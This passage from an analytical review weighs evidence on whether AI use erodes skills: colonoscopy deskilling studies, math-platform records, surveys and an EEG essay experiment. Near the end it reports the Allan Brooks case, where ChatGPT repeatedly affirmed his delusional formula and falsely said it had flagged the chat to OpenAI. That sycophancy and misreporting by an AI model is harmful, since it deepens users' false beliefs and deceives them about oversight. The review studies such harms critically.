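*StudentBench* comes closest to providing a way to measure this. Northcutt and colleagues scored how their tutors taught, using simple rules about wording and the order of turns. These rules can detect whether a tutor asked for an explanation, but not whether it accepted a bad one. But they released their study data, which include more than 175,000 messages between students and AI tutors. Other researchers could count how often each of the 13 tutors let a mistake stand, and check whether students improved less on the unaided test when their tutor did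 so more often.

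## Records of people at work and study, with AI and with earlier tools

Step 5 of the skill-atrophy argument concerns what happens over years, but hardly any trial has followed the same people for longer than a term. Most of the evidence on longer periods comes from the records of hospitals, learning platforms and workplaces. After their clinics began using AI, experienced doctors in Poland found fewer growths when they worked without it, though studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline. Students on a large mathematics platform now spend much less time on problems that a chatbot could solve, and seem to remember less of what those problems teach. None of these studies randomly assigned exposure to AI, so other changes over the same period could explain part of the results.

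### Fewer growths found in Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious places on the screen. The system switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still worked without it on some days. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

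| Procedures | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The 6-point fall in unassisted procedures is statistically significant, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the AI caused it, people who were already experts lost skill, and most of the trials could not have detected such a loss. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who grow used to the system become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it.

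The system only marks places on an image. It doesn't converse and can't agree with a doctor's mistaken view, so the study provides evidence about relying on a tool but none about sycophancy.

### Other explanations for the fall

The centres also became much busier, going from 795 procedures in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave them room for more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors with more patients may search less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each search took.

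The patients' median age also fell, from 62 to 59, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the later group included more men, who have more of them. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the groups probably remain. She also notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned to go without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that detection may vary with the season.

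Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, which found that AI raises detection by about 8 points. But the doctors in their own study found adenomas less often with AI than they had unaided a few months earlier, though the difference may be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' own detection had declined, and that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because it had already weakened the skills of the doctors working without it. The figures would also look much the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

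Detection fell most at the centre where it had been highest, from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent, and barely changed at the centre where it had been lowest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. But that wouldn't explain a fall in the average across all four centres, unless the whole earlier period had been unusually good.

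Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often as before. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real, which seems right.

### No lasting decline in Norway or Japan

The closest follow-up is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

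| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was detectably worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had it, but almost all of that gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each procedure. So the AI did not detectably change these doctors' own ability to find polyps.

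This doesn't completely contradict the Polish result. The plausible range for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Their detection also didn't improve while they had the AI, perhaps because they paid it little attention and so had little chance to become dependent on it. The inexperienced doctors had been learning for well over a year by the last phase, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some harm. Three of them did fewer than 30 procedures each in that phase.

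Pedersen and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the two studies. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who alternate between working with and without AI may get into the habit of waiting for its marks to appear, and may lose that habit once they stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors' decline was real but temporary, which would support step 4 and count against step 5.

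Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at a Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 procedures. Doctors who started with a high detection rate continued to improve in the rooms without AI, and those who started with a low rate showed no significant change. These doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, so Pedersen and colleagues' explanation doesn't account for the difference from Poland.

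The Japanese results also have weaknesses. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that the research team included developers of the AI system. Three years of ordinary experience might also have offset a loss of skill. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues accept that the studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and method to allow a definite conclusion. But a steady loss of skill should have begun to show within three years, and no such loss appeared.

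### Less time on problems a chatbot can solve

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for the effects of chatbots in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online platform for learning mathematics. They had no record of who used AI, so they compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. This is much harder with a graph problem, because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

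The records of study time cover 3.2 million attempts at problems, from fifth grade to college. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 per cent relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3 per cent in high school and 9.0 per cent in middle school, and there was no detectable change among fifth-graders. Older students do more of their work unsupervised, so one would expect this pattern if students were using chatbots.

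Less time could just mean more efficient study. Rismanchian and colleagues therefore turned to a placement test that uses the same two kinds of problem, and that students take either under supervision or alone. The changes below are for word problems relative to graph problems:

| Placement test, eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent per question | No detectable change | −11.6% |
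| Odds of a correct answer on questions testing retention | −25% | +85% |

In unsupervised tests, students were faster at word problems and more often right. This is hard to explain unless many of them had help, because students who had simply become quicker should have been quicker under supervision too.

The fall under supervision matters more here, because it suggests that students knew less when they couldn't get help. If students had previously answered 60 per cent of these questions correctly, a 25 per cent fall in the odds would take them to about 53 per cent. The estimate rests on only 6,698 answers, so it is much less certain than one based on 3.2 million attempts would be. In the same example, the new figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46 per cent to just under 60.

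Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no other explanation they can identify predicts the whole pattern, especially the opposite results with and without supervision. That is a little too strong, because the opposite results could have two separate causes. If students had become worse at reading, which would hurt them more on word problems than on graphs, they would do worse under supervision, while those taking the test alone could use AI to make up for it. But performance on the two kinds of question had followed parallel trends before ChatGPT, so the decline in reading would have had to begin at about the time ChatGPT was released. AI use during study is the more likely cause, though the records can't show that the students who hurried through their practice were the ones who later did badly.

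Different students take the test each year, so the effect is probably growing because more students use chatbots, not because the same people are getting steadily worse. The growth therefore gives little support to step 5. The loss is also mostly missed learning, since the test covered material the students had recently set out to learn.

Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the company that owns ALEKS. Records like theirs are still valuable because students don't always admit to using AI. Rismanchian and colleagues describe earlier research on 70 undergraduates, in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of using AI denied it.

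### Practice among competitive programmers

Competitive programming also produces long records of skill. On the website Codeforces, people solve practice problems and enter contests that give them a rating. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) identified a pattern of practice that seems to indicate AI use and compared it with how fast people's ratings rose.

After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users who showed the pattern more strongly still improved, but a little less. An increase of one standard deviation in the pattern went with rating gains about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6 per cent of the average gain. Among competitors who had passed qualifying rounds where AI was banned, a strengthening pattern seemed to reflect AI use that added to their own practice instead of replacing it.

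Causation could run the other way, since people who are struggling may turn to AI more. The timing of the pattern's increase also didn't clearly match the release of either ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, so the pattern may partly reflect something else. Ratings only compare users with one another, so they would hardly change if everyone on the site became a worse programmer at the same rate.

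### What conversation logs leave out

AI companies have by far the largest records. Anthropic has studied 574,740 conversations between students and its assistant Claude. According to Fan, it classed about 47 per cent of them as "direct", meaning the student gave an instruction and took the result with little engagement. Students most often handed over the more demanding kinds of thinking. Creating something new made up 39.8 per cent of what they delegated, and analysis made up 30.2 per cent. Coursework accounts for about one in eight conversations in Anthropic's wider data.

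This shows that students very commonly use an assistant to get answers on demand, but not that those students are losing skills or failing to build them. A log with the question "What is 1/2 + 1/3?" and the reply 5/6 would look the same whether the student was checking a sum they had already worked out or copied the answer without reading it. If the student never asks about fractions again, they may have mastered the topic, dropped mathematics, or switched to another chatbot.

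Better categories wouldn't solve this, because a log can record the task, the style of the request and the quality of the result, but not what the person can do without the assistant. Records from ALEKS and Codeforces can give some evidence of skill only because those platforms have built-in tests or contests, which general chatbots lack.

Logs are better suited to studying sycophancy itself. If a student gives a wrong answer, such as two fifths, and the assistant agrees, the log contains both the mistake and the endorsement, so researchers could count such cases in real use. They would still need a later test to find out whether the student still believed the wrong answer.

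### Accountants, pilots and older tools

People relied on automation for decades before chatbots, so research on older tools might show the long-term effects. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues. The study followed a group of accountants who had used automated software continuously for more than ten years. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

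This case is closer to step 5 than anything in the trials, because the people were professionals and relied on the tool for years. It also shows that a tool can cause the loss without being sycophantic or even using AI. But it concerns particular routines at one workplace. How serious the loss was depends partly on how quickly the accountants could relearn those routines, since forgetting a procedure that takes an afternoon to relearn is less serious than losing an understanding of accounts.

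The evidence on pilots is less consistent than the usual summaries suggest. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues cite a 2016 study, *Flying the needles*, as evidence that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. Macnamara and colleagues, however, describe pilots who had kept most of their manual skill and had more trouble with the mental side of flying.

People who think the worry is exaggerated often cite calculators. Even Rismanchian and colleagues say that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines made people more efficient without the loss of retention they found on ALEKS, though they present no data on those tools. But chatbots might do harm even if calculators did none, because a student with a calculator still has to read the word problem and decide which numbers to multiply, whereas a chatbot can do the whole problem.

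One comparison with an older tool has experimental support. Dolan describes experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun in which thousands of people learned about a topic from either a chatbot's summary or an ordinary web search. The summary readers put in less effort, even when the researchers gave both groups the same facts. The advice they then wrote on the topic was shorter, less factual and less original. People who used web search seem to have done more of the work themselves and learned more from it.

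Older tools also differ from chatbots in that they don't agree with their users' mistakes. A calculator gives the same sum whatever its user believes, and satellite navigation doesn't tell a driver that a wrong turn was right. We can therefore learn about lost practice from older tools, but almost nothing about the effects of an assistant that agrees with mistakes.

### Whether a lost skill matters

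Some lost skills hardly seem worth worrying about. Rinta-Kahila says that satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their way, but most drivers would not give up the technology to regain that ability. If AI does a task reliably and cheaply, people could spend their time on something more useful than practising it.

Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports a surgeon's version of this argument. Nabil Chehade of the MetroHealth System once worried that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery couldn't deal with complications because they didn't know how to open the abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years later, the technology had improved enough for surgeons to handle many of those complications without open surgery.

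The fear faded in this case, but that depended on the technology improving in time, which nobody could have been sure of in advance. The younger surgeons had also learned another demanding way to operate, whereas someone who has a chatbot do their fractions hasn't necessarily learned anything in exchange.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that doctors may make such an exchange. With AI detecting polyps, they could spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about the growths they find. Van de Sande and colleagues call this skill reallocation and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong. In another letter in the same issue, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov are less hopeful. They cite an experiment in which doctors'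 eyes moved over less of the image when they had AI, which suggests that at least some were waiting for its marks instead of using the freed attention to look elsewhere.

Skills also depend on one another. A student who never learned why fractions need a common denominator will meet the same problem again in algebra, with letters in place of numbers. Dolan reports that the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard makes a similar argument about scientists. Østergaard doubts whether the Nobel-winning developers of AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts protein structures, would have got that far if machines had done their thinking for them as students. This is a strong argument for making learners practise things that AI does well, but a weaker one for adults who already have the advanced skill and no longer use the basic one.

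Another reply is that people need skill to notice when AI is wrong, and doctors already follow its bad advice too often. This reply becomes somewhat weaker as AI improves, because a person who is less accurate than the assistant will often make things worse by overruling it. Having a person check the best current models' addition of fractions is probably close to useless.

Sycophancy strengthens the reply further. An assistant that would answer a neutral question correctly may still go along with a mistake built into the user's question. Its general reliability then offers little protection, and the user needs enough skill to doubt the premise, or at least to ask again without it. In matters of judgement too, someone who describes a quarrel unfairly will probably get advice that suits that description, and only they can notice what they left out.

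These replies all treat skill as a means to something else, but people also value understanding for its own sake. Barcaui told Dolan that there is an "abysmal difference" between handing in work and understanding how it came about. Someone who only needs an invoice added up may not care, but a correct proof isn't enough for someone who wants to know why a theorem is true and can't follow it. And someone deciding whether to end a friendship may want to reach the decision through their own reasons, even if an assistant could have reached the same one faster.

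## Surveys, case reports and brain recordings

The most quoted findings on AI and thinking come from two surveys and a brain-recording experiment, all published in 2025. None of them shows that AI made anyone lose a skill. The surveys collected answers only once, with no measurement from before participants used AI, and the experiment mainly recorded how people worked while ChatGPT was helping them. In opinion polls, many professionals say they fear losing skills, but the polls don't measure whether they have lost any. Sycophancy hardly appears in this evidence, except in reports about people such as Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery.

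### Workers who were confident in the AI

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 usable examples of tasks they had done with it and said whether they had thought critically about each one. They reported doing so in 59 per cent of the examples.

They also rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that AI could do each task. Each extra point of confidence went with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. If someone reported it for 60 per cent of tasks at one level of confidence, we would expect about 43 per cent at the next level up. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task went with about 30 per cent higher odds.

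In the survey by Lee and colleagues, participants were less likely to report thinking critically about a task when they were more confident that AI could do it. General trust in AI had no detectable link with reported critical thinking. Participants' confidence in AI for a particular task may often have been justified, and 55 of them explained that they hadn't thought critically about a task because it was trivial. Lee and colleagues didn't measure how hard the tasks were or whether the AI's answers were right, so they can't distinguish over-reliance from a sensible decision not to check.

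The causation could also be reversed, since someone who checks an answer and finds mistakes will probably become less confident in the AI. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis "does not establish causation".

The survey's other main result was that participants usually said AI reduced the effort of thinking. They compared six kinds of thinking with and without AI, and the share reporting less effort ranged from 55 per cent of examples for evaluating information to 79 per cent for understanding and organising it. These figures rely on participants' memories of how the work felt. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused spending less effort on the task with spending less effort on critical thinking, often when they were happy with the AI's response. For example, a worker who gets a summary in ten seconds and then checks it as carefully as ever might still say that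 the task took less effort.

Some kinds of effort increased. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws complained that it often invented things "to agree with whatever points you are trying to make", and that he lost time checking them. Surveys of this kind rarely include remarks about sycophancy, and here it led to more checking. But the lawyer had noticed the problem, unlike most of the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment.

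### A correlation with three possible explanations

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) links AI use to weak reasoning more directly. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, the heavier AI users among the study's 666 participants tended to show weaker critical thinking. The link was strongest among younger people, and cognitive offloading mediated it.

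Gerlich proposes that AI use leads to offloading, which in turn weakens critical thinking. This would make offloading a mediator, a factor that accounts for some or all of the link between two others. Researchers can test this by comparing people who offload equally. If the link between AI use and critical thinking is weaker in that comparison, offloading counts as a mediator.

This sounds like evidence about causes, but the researcher has to assume the order of the chain. Suppose, as a made-up example, that AI use has a correlation of 0.6 with offloading, and offloading has a correlation of −0.6 with critical thinking. If the whole link runs through offloading, the correlation between AI use and critical thinking will be 0.6 × −0.6 = −0.36, and it will disappear among people who offload equally. At least three explanations predict exactly these numbers:

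- AI use makes people offload more, and offloading weakens their critical thinking.
- People with weaker critical thinking offload more, and therefore use AI more.
- A general preference for shortcuts leads people both to use AI and to practise critical thinking less.

No analysis of the three correlations can distinguish between these explanations. The second is quite plausible, because people who struggle to analyse an argument have more reason to ask a chatbot to do it. Dolan's headline *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025) gives the first explanation, but "People with weaker critical thinking may use more AI tools" would have fitted the data equally well.

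Education is another possible explanation. Gerlich's paper printed one table twice by mistake, and Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) supplies the missing one, adding that the conclusions are unaffected. The new table's figures imply that education level accounts for about 86 per cent of the variation in a measure called "deep thinking activities", and age for about 7 per cent. A single background question rarely explains so much in a survey of adults, so the questions about deep thinking may have partly measured schooling. If they did, and if people with less schooling also used AI more, heavy users would have scored lower even if AI had no effect on them.

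The age difference is also inconclusive. Younger people may be more vulnerable because they are still building their skills, but they may also differ from older people in how much education they have finished or what they use AI for.

### Essays written with and without ChatGPT

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, avoided self-selection, at least at first, by randomly assigning 54 participants, mostly students at universities around Boston, to three groups of 18. One group could use only ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, one could search the web without AI, and one had no tools. Each participant attended three sessions over four months, and in each session had 20 minutes to write an essay on a question such as whether people should always think before they speak.

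Everyone wore a cap with 32 electrodes that recorded electrical activity in the brain (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers used the recordings to estimate connectivity, roughly how strongly the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another. Connectivity was strongest overall in the group without tools, weaker in the web-search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group.

Eighteen people returned for an optional fourth session, and each chose a topic they had already written about. The nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without tools, and the nine who had written without tools used ChatGPT. This session attracted the most attention because the former ChatGPT users' brain connectivity did not reach the highest levels seen in the group that had written unaided from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues call the possible harm from relying on ChatGPT "cognitive debt".

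But the unaided group had reached those levels in its second and third sessions, after some practice at writing under these conditions, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time. According to the paper's summary, their connectivity was higher than the unaided group's had been in its first session. That comparison is also imperfect, because the former ChatGPT users were rewriting an essay on a familiar topic, but it gives no sign that they had fallen below where an ordinary beginner starts. Human teachers also gave their essays good marks.

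### Who could quote their own essay

After each session, the researchers asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. The number who couldn't do so correctly changed a great deal from one session to the next:

| Session | Using ChatGPT | Using web search | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| 2 | 4 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| 3 | 6 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
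| 4, after the swap | 8 of 9 | – | 2 of 9 |

The first row shows the well-known result, which looks very bad for ChatGPT. By the second session, though, participants knew the question was coming, and 14 of the 18 ChatGPT users answered it correctly. Evidently they could remember a sentence all along but had paid little attention to the text the first time.

The fourth session provides clearer evidence of this. Seven of the nine former ChatGPT users could quote their essay after writing it alone, but only one of the nine new users could. The difficulty was therefore linked to the tool people used that day, and three earlier sessions with ChatGPT had not left the former users unable to remember their own writing.

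One result does suggest a longer-lasting effect. Only three of the nine former ChatGPT users recognised all three topics they had written about, compared with all nine of the others. People may remember less about work when a chatbot did much of it, which would be a form of missed learning. But each group had only nine people, so a few forgetful individuals could account for much of the difference.

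The paper is somewhat inconsistent about memory. In their submitted abstract, Kosmyna and colleagues report higher recall among the people who switched to ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with those people's failure to quote. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, point out that the results section and the discussion report opposite quoting results. The counts in the table come from the results section.

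### Problems with the brain recordings

Stanković and colleagues also think the experiment, which had 18 people in its fourth session, was too small. They calculate that it would need about 159 people to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Even for the more usual 80 per cent chance, it would need about 100.

The number of comparisons is also a concern. With 32 electrodes there are nearly 1,000 directed pairs, so if the groups didn't differ, about 50 would still pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. Kosmyna and colleagues list 121 pairs that passed it in the alpha band, a range of brainwave frequencies, when they compared ChatGPT users with people writing alone. The paper mentions a correction for multiple comparisons, but Stanković and colleagues couldn't establish how consistently the researchers had applied it.

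The direction of the differences also varied, so saying that ChatGPT users had weaker connectivity is a simplification. Of the 121 alpha pairs, 79 were stronger in people writing alone and 42 in ChatGPT users. In the beta band, 58 were stronger in ChatGPT users and 49 in people writing alone, though the total strength of those connections was slightly higher in people writing alone.

### Why weaker connectivity doesn't mean lost ability

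Even a large and flawless version of this experiment would not show that ChatGPT users had lost an ability, because the recordings only measure brain activity during a task. Someone riding an escalator uses their leg muscles less than someone climbing the stairs, but may still be able to climb. To find out whether users had lost an ability, researchers would have to test them without ChatGPT.

Copying and editing a chatbot's text is also a different task from composing an essay. Different tasks produce different brain activity, so the difference between the recordings is unsurprising.

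Kosmyna told a reporter for Nature, whose article Scientific American republished as *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can accompany deeper engagement but also inefficient thinking or overload. Kosmyna and colleagues called the drop in connectivity in the ChatGPT group's third session consistent with "neural efficiency", meaning that the brain had adapted to a familiar task, but they interpreted low connectivity in the former ChatGPT users as under-engagement. Stanković and colleagues add that it could also reflect shifts of attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation.

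In the other half of the swap, people who had always written alone showed stronger connectivity when they started using ChatGPT than the original ChatGPT group had shown. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Nature that this was the opposite of what one might expect. He thought the former ChatGPT users' results fitted a worry among creativity researchers that overusing AI leaves people out of practice. But he cautioned that only 18 people took part in the swap and that they were writing on familiar topics.

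Stanković and colleagues also criticize the researchers for not including a group that kept the same tool for the fourth session. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the change came from switching tools and how much from writing about the same topic again.

Kosmyna has been more careful than many people who cite the work. She told Nature that the experiment did not show "dumbness in the brain", and it cannot establish whether habitual chatbot use changes thinking in the long run. The paper's abstract contains a stronger warning, of a "likely decrease in learning skills". The experiment provides decent evidence for step 3 of the argument, that people engage less with an essay when ChatGPT helps to write it. It provides very little for step 4, and it didn't vary how agreeable ChatGPT was.

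### Doctors and nurses who fear losing skills

In March 2026, Ipsos polled 203 American doctors and 152 nurses about AI for Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). Seventy-seven per cent of the doctors and 70 per cent of the nurses said they were concerned about deskilling, a difference that could easily be due to chance with samples of this size. Pennic (2026), in *AMA Survey*, reports that 88 per cent of physicians in an American Medical Association survey expressed concern about skill erosion.

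These polls asked whether people were worried, and a doctor could say yes because they had noticed their own diagnoses getting worse, because they were thinking of younger colleagues, or because they had read about the Polish colonoscopy study. Ipsos also asked 254 patients, and 68 per cent were concerned. Patients have no clinical skills to lose and seldom see their doctors' skills tested, so most of them must have been expressing a general expectation about AI, and many of the doctors and nurses probably were too.

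Seventy-three per cent of the same clinicians were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source. That confidence isn't very reassuring, because radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment often accepted wrong suggestions. But 77 per cent said they verify AI output, mostly by checking trusted databases or following its citations. If that is true, many of them are protecting themselves against the harm they fear.

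Reports of personal loss would be more informative than general worries. *PAUSE* mentions 2024 research in which university students who used ChatGPT heavily said they found it increasingly hard to retain knowledge. They may have been right, though students who were already struggling might also have used ChatGPT more. People can also fail to notice harm, as the Turkish pupils who learned less with the plain chatbot didn't realise it.

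Wolters Kluwer's polls found that the share of doctors using AI several times a day at work rose from 10 per cent in 2025 to 38 per cent in 2026. If regular use weakens clinical skills, far more doctors are now at risk than when the Polish clinics took their measurements.

### Allan Brooks and the formula

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived outside Toronto, had no history of mental illness. He began talking to ChatGPT about mathematics in May 2025, after his eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about pi. Over the next 21 days, he spent 300 hours on the conversation, more than 14 hours a day, and came to believe that he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. The New York Times reported the case that August, in an article that also appeared in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it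 happens*.

Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him that the discovery was real. Nolan (2025), in Fortune's Chinese edition, describes an analysis of the chat logs by Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. Adler found that ChatGPT had also repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI.

Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks give up the belief. When he then confronted ChatGPT, it said that none of it was real, Michigan Public (2026) reports. ChatGPT may have been agreeing with him again, because Brooks had stopped believing by then. He told the station that he had suicidal thoughts and is now in therapy. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that he is also suing OpenAI, so some of the public claims about what ChatGPT did to him are now allegations in a legal dispute.

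The case shows that a person can question a belief repeatedly without testing it. Brooks took all 50 of his checks to the chatbot that had encouraged the belief, much like the user in Chandra and colleagues' model of delusional spirals, who hears only from the bot. As a recruiter, he was also unlikely to find the flaw in a novel formula by himself. He needed an opinion from outside the conversation. So did a man named James, who was convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot until he read the New York Times article about Brooks and recognised his own experience.

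It also shows that withdrawing one bad update did not end the problem. Milton dates the start of Brooks's conversation to 6 May, about a week after OpenAI began removing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

The case can't show how often this happens. Reporters wrote about Brooks because his story was extreme, and nobody knows how many people had long conversations about mathematics with ChatGPT that spring and ended up with, at worst, a few wrong ideas. If this happened to only one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, there would still be 500 cases for newspapers to report.

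The case also does not show that Brooks lost any skill. Nobody tested his reasoning before or after May, and holding a false belief for three weeks is a failure of calibration, however serious the consequences. If anything, the ending suggests that he could still weigh evidence, because he changed his mind when he finally got some from another source.
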